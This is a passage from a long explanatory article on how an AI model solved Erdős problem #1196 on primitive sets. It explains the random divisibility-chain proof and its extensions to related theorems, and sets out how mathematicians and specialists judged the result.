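Another reply called the method "robust" because many slight variations of it lead to a solution. Its author doubted that GPT could find a completely new approach by chance, since there are far too many possibilities to try at random, and argued that if a model did find one, something had probably led it there. The ten runs fit this explanation, but they don't show what led the model to the approach.

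### What ten runs on one problem can show

The results are strong evidence that Price's run was not a rare accident. If all eight proofs are correct, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the model's success rate on #1196 between about 44% and 97%. Some proofs could contain errors, since Tao said he read the outputs quickly and nobody appears to have checked each proof in Lean. But even four correct proofs would be strong evidence, because if the true success rate were one in a thousand, the chance of getting four in ten runs would be about one in five billion.

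It is less clear how typical the von Mangoldt chain was. An idea that appears in a quarter of runs would be missing from a set of ten about 6% of the time. Price may have been lucky to get such a simple version of the proof, even though the model was likely to find some proof.

Arb asked the model not to search, which was a weaker safeguard than the block on internet access that Tao had suggested. Price's solution was online by the time of the runs, so a model that ignored the request could have found it. But the outputs make copying unlikely, because a copied proof would probably have used the von Mangoldt chain, as Price's did, and would not have included new constructions such as the random timers. Tao does not mention whether Arb announced the experiment in advance.

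Arb also knew that GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved the problem, and tested it for that reason. The high success rate therefore can't serve as an estimate for other open problems. It also doesn't remove Tao's concern about survivor bias across the catalogue. People may have tried the same model on hundreds of problems that it almost never solves, with #1196 becoming famous because it was one of the exceptions.

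### Repeat runs on other problems and with other models

In repeated attempts on other Erdős problems, success rates varied widely. In tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra settled #74 in six of six attempts, #126 in four of four, #1 in two of four, and #548 and #571 in one of three. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures settled none of them. The attempts had different budgets and settings, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a single announced success can be on a problem the model solves every time or on one it usually fails to solve.

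Repeated solutions to the same problem sometimes used different arguments. On a first, superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six solutions of #74 and three among the four of #126. The two solutions of #1 seemed essentially identical. Arb's runs were similarly mixed, sharing one general approach but carrying it out in several ways.

*h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, offers a better design for such tests. For six other Erdős problems, it reports 16 runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, nine with GPT-5.4 and ten with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with a spending limit of $300. It counts every run, including those that ended in a technical fault. For example, all 16 runs of the paper's system on #125 ended in software timeouts and were counted as failures. Under the same rule, Arb's run 8 is a failure, so the result is eight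 out of ten rather than eight out of nine.

Readers posted reruns of #1196 with other models online, but each was a single attempt. A larger test came in October 2026, when Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents 50 problems, including #1196. Forty of the 50 already had solutions. Without outside sources, the agents each solved between zero and seven of those 40, and most of their successes were on three problems that people had solved with short constructions. #1196 was not one of those three, since its solution came from an AI.

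These low scores don't contradict Arb's result, because Yao and colleagues accepted only formal proofs in Lean, which are much harder to produce than the ordinary written proofs Arb asked for. The study also shows why a test should block internet access and not merely discourage its use. With a live connection, the best agent solved 27 of the 40 problems, and nearly all of the agents' successes came after they had fetched the published solution.

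Newer models are also harder to test on #1196, because the published proof may be in their training data. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude a problem from a model's score if an earlier model in the same family produced the solution. This rule excludes #1196 from the scores of OpenAI's later models, even when they have no internet access.

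## How mathematicians rewrote the proof and extended the method

Tao divides mathematical work into generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Most of the human effort on #1196 went into digesting the proof. This took longer than the other two stages, but the first version of the joint paper still came out 18 days after the run. Much of the work happened in the public discussion thread, where contributors restated the argument in several ways.

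### Why some random chain had to work

A random divisibility chain that hits every number often enough gives an upper bound for every primitive set. Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* shows that the converse holds. Suppose each whole number n has a weight ν(n) and no primitive set has a total weight above M. Then one can spread a total mass of at most M over divisibility chains so that the chains through each n have a combined mass of at least ν(n). The proof combines linear programming duality, a standard principle of optimization, with a 1986 theorem by Richard Stanley about ordered sets.

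So if the conjecture was true, a suitable random chain could prove it without any loss. Erdős's argument stopped at e^γ ≈ 1.781 because of the particular chain it used. The duality also lets a mathematician prove a bound by finding one good distribution of chains, instead of showing directly that no primitive set exceeds it.

However, the duality does not show how to find it. According to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the additional insight was that Markov chains can be used to find it very efficiently. One formula for the chain's steps then describes the whole process.

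### The flow network

The first reformulation removes the randomness. Every number sends fixed amounts of flow down to its divisors, and the amount from nq to n is

Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

This is the mass that the von Mangoldt chain would carry along that step if every number n held its target of 1/(n log n). By the divisor identity, the flow leaving n is exactly 1/(n log n). By Mertens's estimate, the flow entering n is almost the same, differing by at most a constant times 1/(n log² n).

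Now take a finite primitive set A of numbers that are all at least x. Let Ω be the set of numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A, including the members themselves. For example, if x = 5 and A = {12, 18, 20}, then Ω = {5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 18, 20}.

All the flow into a member of A comes from outside Ω. Suppose, for example, that 12 is in A. If Ω contained a larger multiple of 12, that multiple would divide some member of A. Then 12 would divide that member too, which is impossible because A is primitive. The total flow into Ω is therefore at least the Erdős sum of A, apart from a small error.

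Flow can leave Ω only by crossing below x, because any divisor of a number in Ω that is at least x also belongs to Ω. In the example, the flow from 12 to 6 stays in Ω, while the flows from 12 to 4 and 3 leave it. The total flow crossing below x is at most 1 + O(1/log x), by the same calculation as in the basic proof.

The flows into and out of Ω differ only by the sum of the small imbalances at its members, which is O(1/log x), so f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

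This version shows how much inaccuracy the proof can tolerate. The imbalances may be positive or negative, so the argument needs neither starting masses nor the exact inequality that keeps them nonnegative. The argument also works for other regions. For any downward chain whose weights never receive more than their target, the members of a primitive set in a region S have total weight at most the flow leaving S. The paper calls this a "cut-capacity inequality".

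A similar refinement covers primitive sets of large numbers that share no prime factor with a fixed number q. The limit then falls from 1 to the proportion of whole numbers that share no prime factor with q, which is 1/2 for odd numbers and 1/3 for numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Both extensions came from comments GPT generated when the mathematicians used it to proofread the paper and suggest additions. They discarded several of its other suggestions.

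### The invariant weight

With the target 1/(n log n), slightly too little mass arrives at each number, and the starting masses make up the difference. Tao conjectured that a nearby weight would be in exact balance, and George Lowther, another contributor to the thread, proved that such a weight exists. The formula that Sawin and Barreto found for it is the one that several of Arb's runs also produced:

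ν(1) = 1 and ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ log n/(ζ(s) n^s) ds for n > 1.

Checking the balance takes a few lines. The chain moves from nq to n with probability Λ(q)/log(nq). Multiplying ν(nq) by this probability cancels the logarithm, so the mass arriving from nq is

∫₁^∞ Λ(q)/(ζ(s) (nq)^s) ds.

The sum of Λ(q)/q^s over all q equals −ζ′(s)/ζ(s). Adding the contributions from every q therefore gives

∫₁^∞ (−ζ′(s)/ζ(s)²) n^(−s) ds.

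The expression in brackets is the derivative of 1/ζ(s), so integration by parts recovers ν(n) exactly. For n = 1, the integral is the total increase of 1/ζ(s), which rises from 0 at s = 1 towards 1 as s grows. Exactly one unit of mass therefore reaches the number 1.

Reversing the chain gives a very short proof. An upward chain that starts at 1 hits each n with probability exactly ν(n), so the members of any primitive set have a total weight of at most 1. The proof uses neither the lower limit x nor the upper limit X.

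An error appears only on returning to the traditional score, since

ν(n) = (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)) × 1/(n log n).

At n = 1,000,000 the two weights differ by about 8%. The formula separates an exact statement about primitive sets from the discrepancy introduced by measuring them with the weight 1/(n log n).

### A sharper error term

For primitive sets of numbers from x upwards, the invariant weight gives a bound of 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x). Nat Sothanaphan, working with GPT, analysed a variant of the paper's main argument and halved the constant:

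f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

For sets that start at a million, the main terms of these bounds are about 1.084 and 1.042.

The γ comes from the last step of the basic proof, which adds 1/n over all n below x and divides the result by log x. The sum is log x + γ, apart from an error that quickly becomes negligible. A more precise form of Mertens's estimate reduces the other errors to O(1/log² x).

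The true error may be much smaller still. The sums for numbers with exactly k prime factors approach 1 almost exponentially fast as k grows. The paper suggests that proving a much better error term might require assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved as of May 2026.

It might also need another chain. When the von Mangoldt chain jumps over a primitive set, the mass it carries adds nothing to the set's sum, but the bound still includes that mass.

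### The zeta process

The random timers in some of Arb Research's runs made clear the meaning of the formula for ν, which looks arbitrary at first. A contributor to the thread on Bloom's page for #1196 developed the timers into a single process.

Each prime p has an endless row of independent timers, each still running at time s with probability p^(−s). At any time s > 1, the exponent of p is the number of timers before the first one in the row that has rung. Multiplying these prime powers together over all primes gives a whole number, Z_s.

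Z_s follows the *zeta distribution*, meaning that it equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s). As time passes, more timers ring and the exponents can only fall, so every later value of Z_s divides every earlier one. The process forms one continuous divisibility chain, which comes down from arbitrarily large numbers near s = 1 and ends at 1.

Suppose that the process is at 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The first two timers for 2 and the first timer for 3 must still be running, and the next timer in each row must have rung. Three things can happen next:

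- If the second timer for 2 rings, one factor of 2 disappears and the process moves to 6.
- If the first timer for 2 rings, both factors of 2 disappear and the process moves to 3.
- If the timer for 3 rings, the process moves to 4.

The first two events each happen at a rate of log 2 and the third at a rate of log 3, the same proportions as in the von Mangoldt chain. The example also shows why that chain can remove a prime power in one step. When an early timer rings, the later timers in its row no longer count.

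The rates add up to log n, so the process leaves n at that rate whenever it is there. Multiplying by the probability of being at n and integrating over all times gives the probability of ever visiting n:

∫₁^∞ log n × 1/(ζ(s) n^s) ds = ν(n).

The invariant weight is therefore the chance that a number appears in this process.

The timers for different primes are independent, so ordinary tools of probability apply. The contributor sketched new derivations of weak forms of several classical results, including the Hardy–Ramanujan law (a typical large number n has about log log n different prime factors) and Dickman's theorem on how often a number has only relatively small prime factors. The sketches use a smoother kind of average than ordinary counting, and turning them into the usual theorems would take more work.

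Richard Arratia and others had already studied zeta distributions at fixed values of s. The new idea was to join the distributions for all s into one divisibility chain. Tao sees this as the beginning of a "developmental anatomy of integers", which would study how numbers gain and lose prime factors over time. In this picture, a primitive set marks a stage that each developing number passes through at most once. So far this is a research programme that has mostly produced new proofs of known results.

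### Six theorems from one method

The paper proves six main theorems with random chains. The roles of people and AI differed from one to the next:

| Theorem | Status before April 2026 | AI in the initial chain proof | Lean proof reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1196 | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes, with Gauss |
| #164: the primes have the largest Erdős sum | Lichtman proved it in 2022 | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted; people supplied the downward chain and key inequalities | Yes, with Codex |
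| 2 is Erdős strong | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted | Yes, with Codex |
| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted | No |
| #1217: infinite divisibility chains | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro | No |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | Its authors proved it in 2004 | None reported | No |

People wrote and reviewed the final versions of all six proofs, sometimes starting from AI output. Boris Alexeev used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to produce the Lean code for #164 and for the theorem about 2. The code uses flow networks instead of Markov chains and contains two proofs of #164. The paper reports Lean proofs of three main theorems, although Tao counted only two in his post of 4 May.

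### The primes and the number 2

To prove that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes, the method puts a mass of 1/(p log p) on each prime p and moves it upwards from numbers to their multiples. If every composite number n then receives exactly 1/(n log n), the sum for any primitive set is at most the total starting mass, which is the primes' sum of about 1.637.

This requires every downward chain to pass through a prime, and the von Mangoldt chain sometimes doesn't. From 8 it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the move to 1 skips the prime 2. The proof redirects that move to 2, so the chain goes from 8 to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3. It treats other prime powers the same way. No other composite number needs a change, because dividing it by a prime power can't give 1.

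The redirected moves bring extra mass to the primes, and this mass must not push any prime over its target. For the prime 2, the original moves supply at most 2/3 of the target and the redirected ones add about 0.16 of it. For a larger prime, the original moves can supply more of the target, but the extra mass is smaller. The paper's exact inequality leaves just enough room for the extra mass at every prime. Unlike Lichtman's earlier proof, this one doesn't need separate estimates for small numbers.

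The theorem about 2 states that no primitive set of even numbers has a larger Erdős sum than the set {2}, whose sum is 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721. This was the one case that Lichtman's work on Erdős strong primes had left open.

Here the chain stays the same and the target changes. Halving every member of a primitive set of even numbers gives another primitive set, and the corresponding weight, after doubling, is 1/(n log(2n)). The proof starts a mass of 1/log 2 at the number 1 and sends it upwards along the von Mangoldt chain. For this to work, every m ≥ 1 must satisfy

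Σ Λ(q)/(q log(mq) log(2mq)) ≤ 1/log(2m), summed over all q ≥ 2.

The inequality comes from the comparison with powers of 2 used in the basic proof. The extra 2 inside the logarithm produces a factor that cancels most of the upper bound, and the remaining integral equals 1/log(2m). The von Mangoldt chain's jumps cause no problem because all the mass starts at 1.

Together with Lichtman's result for the odd primes, this gives a further proof of #164.

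### Odd numbers and the Banks–Martin conjecture

The odd Banks–Martin conjecture is the revised conjecture that Lichtman had seen as a possible route to #1196. Under this conjecture, the set of odd numbers with exactly k prime factors has the largest Erdős sum of any primitive set of odd numbers with at least k prime factors each. The paper proves this for the numbers built from any collection of odd primes. It follows that, for any such collection, the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors never increases as k grows.

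A chain for this theorem must pass through a number with exactly k prime factors. The von Mangoldt chain can jump from k + 1 factors to k − 1, so the proof allows it to remove only one prime at a time. This resembles the prime chain that contributors had compared with the original one, but with different probabilities. If p divides n exactly v times, the chain removes one factor of p with a probability proportional to

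v × p/(p − 2) × log p.

The additional factor p/(p − 2) makes the chain more likely to remove small primes. It equals 3 for p = 3 and 5/3 for p = 5, and approaches 1 for large p. From 45 = 3 × 3 × 5, the chain moves to 15 with probability 0.711 and to 9 with probability 0.289. Without the factor, the probabilities would be 0.577 and 0.423.

This adjustment keeps the mass arriving at m within its target. Let L = log m, and let λ be the corresponding sum with the additional factors, in which each prime factor p of m contributes p/(p − 2) × log p. The proof splits the arriving mass, as a fraction of the target, into two parts. One is at most 1/2 − L/(2λ) and the other is at most 1/2 + L/(2λ), so their sum is at most 1.

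The bound for the second part depends on an inequality about all odd primes. ChatGPT ran numerical experiments that guided its proof. The final step uses interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks possible rounding errors.

The factor p/(p − 2) is undefined at p = 2, which is consistent with the known failure of the original conjecture for even numbers. The theorem gives another proof of #1196 by Lichtman's route, but without the error term O(1/log x).

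### Infinite divisibility chains

The goal in Problem #1217 is to find a long divisibility chain inside a large enough set, whereas the earlier argument limits the size of sets that contain no divisibility chain.

The sum of 1/(n log n) over the whole numbers from 2 to x is about log log x. Suppose that, for arbitrarily large x, the members of A up to x contribute at least a share close to Δ of this sum. Then, by the theorem, A contains an infinite divisibility chain with at least about Δ log log x members up to x, again for arbitrarily large x. log log x grows extremely slowly and is only about 5.4 when x is 1 followed by 100 zeros.

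The proof uses the upward von Mangoldt chain with the invariant weight ν. The chain starts at 1, never stops, and hits each n with probability ν(n). The average number of members of A that it hits up to x is the sum of their weights, which is about Δ log log x for suitable x, so some path of the chain must hit at least that many.

That argument works for one x at a time, but the average could come from a few rare chains that meet a huge number of members, and those chains could change with x. To rule this out, the proof also bounds the average of the square of the number of members a chain meets. A standard theorem in probability then gives a single chain that meets many members for infinitely many x.

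#1196, the intended stepping stone to this result, gives only a separate finite chain for each x, and the paper finds no obvious way to glue these chains together. The new method closed the gap because it builds an infinite chain from the start.

### An inequality with a different random walk

The sixth theorem concerns primitive sets of numbers between y/x and y, and scores each member n by 1/n. Without the condition that no member divides another, the total could be about log x. Rudolf Ahlswede, Levon Khachatrian and Sárközy proved that for a primitive set it is at most a constant times

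log x/√(log log x), whenever 3 ≤ x ≤ y.

The new proof uses a chain without von Mangoldt weights. It starts from numbers with no prime factor below x and repeatedly multiplies by a random power of a prime no larger than x. Multiplying by powers of k different primes gives the same number in any of the k! possible orders. Adding up the probabilities of these orders relates the chance of reaching that number to the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting rare events. In this model, the number of prime powers has a mean of about log log x, so no value of k has a probability greater than a constant divided by √(log log x), which is the source of the square root in the theorem.

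The example shows that the framework is useful beyond one clever choice of weights. However, for y = x, the chain argument doesn't recover the best possible constant, which has been known since the 1960s.

### Uses outside the original problem

Przemek Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro applied the method to #858 within two weeks of Price's run. The problem is to find how large the sum of 1/n can be over a set of numbers up to N that follows a weaker rule, under which no member a may divide another member b if every prime factor of b/a is larger than a.

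In the flow version of the solution, each number above 1 sends all its flow to one smaller number. For example, 6 sends its flow to 2, while 12 sends its flow to 1. For large N, numbers above roughly N^0.280 send out more than they receive, and smaller numbers do the opposite. The best set consists essentially of the numbers above this threshold that send their flow to a number below it. Its sum is about 0.6188 × log N. The constant is slightly larger than the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which is about 0.6180.

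The solution to #858 is less fully formalized than the solution to #1196. The thread on Bloom's page for #858 links to a Lean version that covers the chain argument but leaves two gaps, one for Mertens's theorem. Another user accepted that gap but asked Chojecki to prove the second, which combined two separate claims. The page lists the problem as "Solved", without the Lean label. Chojecki also tried almost the same method on #856.

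The approach carries over to other objects that break into basic parts. Sawin observed that it works for polynomials over finite number systems, which factor into irreducible polynomials as whole numbers factor into primes. Ofir Gorodetsky observed the same for permutations, which break into cycles. A polynomial's degree corresponds to log n, since it is the sum of the degrees of its irreducible factors. For a permutation, the number of objects it rearranges corresponds to log n, since it is the sum of the cycle lengths.

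These uses all came from people who took part in discussions on the Erdős Problems website, so they don't yet show how widely the method will spread. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (November 2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to develop and check proofs, and thanks Lichtman for guidance. It draws on the work of Banks and Martin and of Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong. The paper is better evidence of continued interest in Erdős sums than of the new method's influence.

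### Where the method fails

Problem #143 concerns sets of real numbers and rules out near-divisibility as well as exact divisibility. For any two different members x and y of the set, every whole-number multiple of x must be at least 1 away from y. The question is whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over such a set must be finite. For sets of whole numbers, the condition is the same as being primitive, and Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum is finite.

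Real numbers have no divisibility chains to use, because one number can nearly divide a second, and the second a third, without the first nearly dividing the third. For example, 2 × 10.3 is within 1 of 20, and 5 × 20 is 100, but no multiple of 10.3 is within 1 of 100. A set could therefore contain more than one term of a sequence of near-divisors, so the first step of the method fails.

The best result came from a different tool, GCD graphs, which Koukoulopoulos and James Maynard had introduced to study how well fractions approximate real numbers. Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman used them in *Erdős's integer dilation approximation problem and GCD graphs* (2025) to prove that the sum of 1/x over the members up to N grows more slowly than log N. This answered a question Erdős had asked in 1948. Whether the sum in #143 must be finite is a harder question, which the May 2026 paper lists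 as open.

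## How Lichtman and other specialists judged the result

The proof settled a question that Jared Duker Lichtman had pursued for years and replaced his bound of 1.399, yet he praised it more warmly than almost anyone. Terence Tao admired the method but suspected the problem had been easier than people believed. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", which he would not have said of AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems.

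### Lichtman's response

Lichtman first heard of #164, the conjecture about the primes, in his last year as an undergraduate, and he thought about it at night and in his spare time. He worked on #164 for four years, "even when my mentors recommended against it", as he wrote on X, and he also had #1196 in mind during those years. After proving #164, he spent another three years on #1196, which gives the seven years that news reports mention.

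Lichtman told More or Less that he was "immediately very skeptical" when the email about Price's proof arrived. An amateur had run a chatbot on the problem, and the text looked raw and unstructured. After sifting through it for about an hour, he saw that the argument was correct and thought its idea was "very nice".

Lichtman said he was immediately happy and started working on related problems. He argued that mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true, and that nobody would expect him to be upset if a human colleague had found the answer. The programme aired in May 2026. BBC Mundo's September article opens with much the same script in Spanish, so it probably draws on the same interview and isn't evidence of what he thought four months later.

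### A proof from "The Book"

"I would say this is a Book Proof of the result," Lichtman wrote on X, in a post that Physics World quotes. He explained that a proof belongs in The Book if it is compact and elegant enough for God to have written it down. Erdős's God, the keeper of The Book, was partly a joke, according to Quanta Magazine.

The phrase is high praise for a proof, but it doesn't measure how difficult or important the theorem is. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a standard example, takes only a few lines.

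Thomas Bloom also used the phrase. Lichtman wrote that when he told Bloom about the history of the conjecture, Bloom replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?"

In the same posts, Lichtman disputed the idea that #1196 had stayed open because nobody had noticed it. He wrote that he had often raised it with James Maynard, a Fields Medalist who supervised his doctorate, and had consulted Andrew Granville, Carl Pomerance, Kannan Soundararajan and Jacob Fox. He found the proof strikingly compact in hindsight, but called the construction "quite special among many similar variations".

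We can tell from the names that leading mathematicians knew of the problem, but not how hard they tried to solve it. Consulting someone can mean a single conversation, and Lichtman's 2022 paper is the only published work between 1935 and April 2026 that lowered the limit for sets of large numbers. Arb Research's repeat runs produced other ways to reach the result, which is also evidence against his claim that the construction was so special.

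### Tao's assessment

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard sequence of moves. He thought the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that a mental block had kept people from seeing this.

In a forum comment that The Decoder quotes, he wrote that the proof had revealed a link between Markov processes and the anatomy of integers, the study of how whole numbers break into prime factors. He said this would be a contribution "that goes well beyond the solution of this particular Erdos problem".

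Tao also saw precursors in older work. One is an identity named after Olivier Ramaré, which number theorists use to study functions on short intervals. It corresponds to a random process that removes one of a number's distinct prime factors, each with equal probability. Tao remarked on Bloom's page that such processes seem to be "secretly present" in much of analytic number theory. But the process from Ramaré's identity would probably not help with #1196, because it is far from preserving the weight 1/(n log n).

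He told Scientific American that the work was "a nice achievement" but that it was too early to judge its long-term significance. Quanta Magazine reported that by August he had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work.

Lichtman and Tao agree on more than their best-known remarks suggest. Both thought that the new proof departed from earlier work at the first step, and both expected the method to matter more than the theorem. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". His verdict is compatible with Tao's view that the problem was easy, since an easy problem can have a short and beautiful proof.

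Lichtman and Tao differ on how hard the proof was to find. Lichtman stressed how few variations of the construction would work, while Tao, after reading Arb's outputs, called the problem "quite tractable".

Lichtman was also more confident about the method's importance. He had felt since graduate school that these problems belonged together, and he told Scientific American that the new method was confirming this intuition. The joint paper, which appeared a week later, supports him. It uses random chains to prove six theorems, including the odd Banks–Martin conjecture, a form of what mathematicians had long viewed as a "master theorem" for the area. But all six concern primitive sets or divisibility chains, so they don't settle Tao's question about the method's wider significance.

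Lichtman and Tao also described the model's abilities differently. Lichtman told More or Less that AI could now supply intuitions as "a trusted colleague could", like someone down the hall whose crazy ideas sometimes work. Tao tentatively suggested that the models were still weak at developing a strategy and constructing a new, coherent narrative, though good at explaining narratives people had already written.

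### What the wrong turn was

Specialists agreed that earlier work had started in the wrong direction, but at first they gave incompatible descriptions of the mistake.

Lichtman wrote on X that all work since 1935 had implicitly accepted the "gambit" of passing from analysis to probability. Castelvecchi found the same explanation in several online comments. The explanation seems odd at first because the published proof also uses probability, in the form of random chains.

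Lichtman was probably referring to Erdős's use of densities, which are probabilities. The old argument lost a factor of e^γ by using them. The new proof also uses probability, but only to choose the next divisor, and its target remains 1/(a log a) throughout.

Tao first blamed a move into a continuous setting. Another contributor to the thread on Bloom's page objected that Erdős's argument and the later ones that built on it, including Lichtman's, were discrete.

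The contributor knew of one relevant paper that used a continuous setting, by Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong. It estimates the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly k prime factors by an integral in k variables. For those sets, its estimate is better than any that the random chains provide, so the continuous setting was a reasonable choice there.

The contributor suggested that the old approach was, if anything, "too discrete". In Erdős's argument, each whole number belongs to at most one class, so it counts fully towards one member of the set or not at all. The von Mangoldt chain can split the mass at a number among several smaller numbers, so the contributor saw the Mertens chain as a deterministic approximation to the von Mangoldt chain.

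Tao then revised his description, writing that the older arguments mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new ones track all its prime factors.

The numbers 2,020 = 2 × 2 × 5 × 101 and 2,121 = 3 × 7 × 101 illustrate the difference. They are similar in size and have the same largest prime factor, so Erdős's argument gives them nearly equal densities, although they share no other prime factor. The Mertens chain can move only to 20 from 2,020 and only to 21 from 2,121. The von Mangoldt chain can move from 2,020 to 1,010, 505, 404 or 20, and from 2,121 to 707, 303 or 21.

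Lichtman replied that these were "exactly my thoughts in different language". He had planned to record the k largest prime factors, which might have captured all of them in the limit, but the integrals had held him up. He found it satisfying to see the new proof cut that "Gordian knot". Tao's first description therefore fits where Lichtman got stuck, but not how Erdős began.

Tao's revised description has the best support, because Lichtman's theorem about L-primitive sets backs it. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* cites the same theorem to explain why moving away from the Mertens chain helps.

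The old first step was the wrong choice only for #1196. Erdős used it to prove the first upper bound for all primitive sets, and Lichtman's refinement of it led to the first proof of #164.

### Known tools and an easy problem

All the main ingredients of the proof were already familiar. The divisor identity for the von Mangoldt function and Mertens's estimate are standard, and the random chain comes from Lubell's proof of Sperner's theorem. Tao wrote that the Arb runs had succeeded by using "various existing tools from discrete mathematics".

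In the thread that pr337h4m started, one reader argued that language models have such successes because they can draw on more theories than any one person can and have no fear of looking silly. Another reader noted that some Erdős problems become almost trivial with later techniques. This reader's former professor, who had written a paper with Erdős, once set such a problem as a quiz question for undergraduates.

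The tools used in the solution are older than the conjecture's first appearance in print. The von Mangoldt function and Mertens's estimate date from the nineteenth century, and Lubell published his proof in 1966. Nobody combined them for more than fifty years, although doing so was easy, which suggests that the combination was hard to see.

Breadth of knowledge is a more plausible explanation, since the proof applies a tool from the study of ordered sets to number theory. But breadth alone should have produced many more results like this by then. Litt told Castelvecchi that he was puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning had not made big discoveries. He criticised the hype and was fairly unimpressed by AI's results so far, but he thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential.

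A proof can be original even if it uses known tools, as most human proofs do. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of AI solutions. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that "can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics". The proof of #1196 belongs near the second end, because nobody has reported an earlier proof and specialists had been following a different approach.

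The mathematician Joshua Zelinsky made a similar case on Reddit. He already knew of #1196, though it was less famous than some Erdős problems, and he pointed to earlier work on it and closely related questions. He argued that the AI had neither made a small change to a published argument nor found most of the answer in an obscure paper. He expected the new approach to inspire further proofs.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data. The proof of #1196 is evidence against a strict version of that view, because its ingredients were probably in the training data but the complete proof apparently was not. It doesn't show that a model can invent a new kind of mathematics.

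Lichtman may have had this distinction in mind. According to one reader's account of his posts, he would call the proof "clever" but not "original". Another reader defended the distinction, arguing that research also involves inventing definitions and concepts. By that stricter standard, much of the originality came afterwards, when people isolated the von Mangoldt chain, found its invariant weight and developed the zeta process from hints in the Arb outputs.

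The objection that few people had tried the problem is harder to dismiss, because the published record contains little direct work on #1196 and Lichtman's list of experts only partly makes up for that. However, Lichtman spent years on the problem with a specialist's knowledge and didn't find the proof, so it can't have been so easy that any competent number theorist would solve it on a first attempt.

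### The assessors' interests

Lichtman and Tao both have links to Math Inc., the start-up whose software Barreto used to check the theorem in Lean. *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, written by Harrison Dahme for the investor Hack VC, lists Lichtman as part of the company's team. Hack VC has a reason to advertise the company, but Lichtman's own words support the connection. In the abstract of *Scaling up autoformalization*, a talk he gave two weeks before Price's run, Lichtman (2026) presented the company's agent Gauss and wrote that "we" were pleased to share an open-source version.

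The joint paper credits Gauss with the Lean proof but lists only Stanford as Lichtman's affiliation, so readers would not learn from it that he had a link to the company behind Gauss.

Tao's link is less clear. Dahme writes that Math Inc. is the only company Tao works with, but doesn't explain what the work involves or whether the company pays him. Tao also has a research interest in AI for mathematics. According to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026), a six-person team including him received $250,000 from the Laude Institute to develop an AI research partner. The university announced the grant two days after Price's run.

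Two of the joint paper's other authors have closer ties to OpenAI, which made the model. The paper gives Boris Alexeev's address as OpenAI, and Barreto had said he would soon join the company.

One Hacker News reader thought an ethics commission should perhaps investigate Lichtman and Tao, but their interests have little bearing on whether the theorem is true. Although Math Inc. produced the Lean proof, the code is public, so anyone can run the checker and compare the formal statement with the conjecture.

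The interests matter more for judgements of beauty and importance, which no computer can check. Math Inc. sells verification of AI output, so it benefits when people take AI-generated proofs seriously, and a "Book Proof" that its own software has certified is good publicity. This is a reason to discount Lichtman's praise somewhat.

He also had a personal stake in how people saw the problem. If #1196 was easy, he had missed an easy proof for seven years, so he had a reason to stress its difficulty whether or not he worked with a start-up. But the proof also improved on his best bound and made his planned extension unnecessary, which could have tempted him to belittle the proof.

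Tao's comments are harder to explain by self-interest. He said that the problem was easier than expected, that the successful run might have been lucky, and that people were not reporting the failures. Someone who wanted to promote AI would be unlikely to volunteer this. Litt is openly critical of the hype and gave a more restrained verdict, but even he set #1196 apart from AI's earlier Erdős solutions.

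## How it compares with other Erdős problems solved with AI

Litt found #1196 more interesting than AI's earlier Erdős solutions, but those solutions differed a great deal from one another. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, Scientific American reported, and most of that help was literature search. A simple count therefore treats a forgotten reference and an original proof as equals. Five questions help to separate them:

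- Had mathematicians seriously tried to solve the problem?
- Was the answer already in print?
- How much did people guide the model?
- Was the method new to the subject?
- Did the solution lead to anything else?

| Problem | Earlier work | Answer already in print? | Guidance from people | Method | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #333, sums of sets (December 2025) | Erdős had settled it | Yes, since 1977 | None, according to Barreto | No new result | A call for better literature searches |
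| #728, divisibility of factorials (January 2026) | Little direct work known | No, but similar results were | Feedback after a first attempt | Standard | Nothing major so far |
| #1196, primitive sets (April 2026) | One better bound since 1935, though leading specialists knew the question | No | One short prompt | New to the subject, built from familiar tools | Answers to three more open questions in the joint paper, and to #858 |
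| #90, unit distances (May 2026) | Many papers since 1946 | No, but related ideas were | None, according to OpenAI | Number theory applied to geometry | A sharper bound and a disproof about sums and products |
| #119, products of distances (2026) | Partial answers in 1980 and 1991 | A 44-page argument existed | Unclear | Much shorter than the earlier argument | A proof of about a page |
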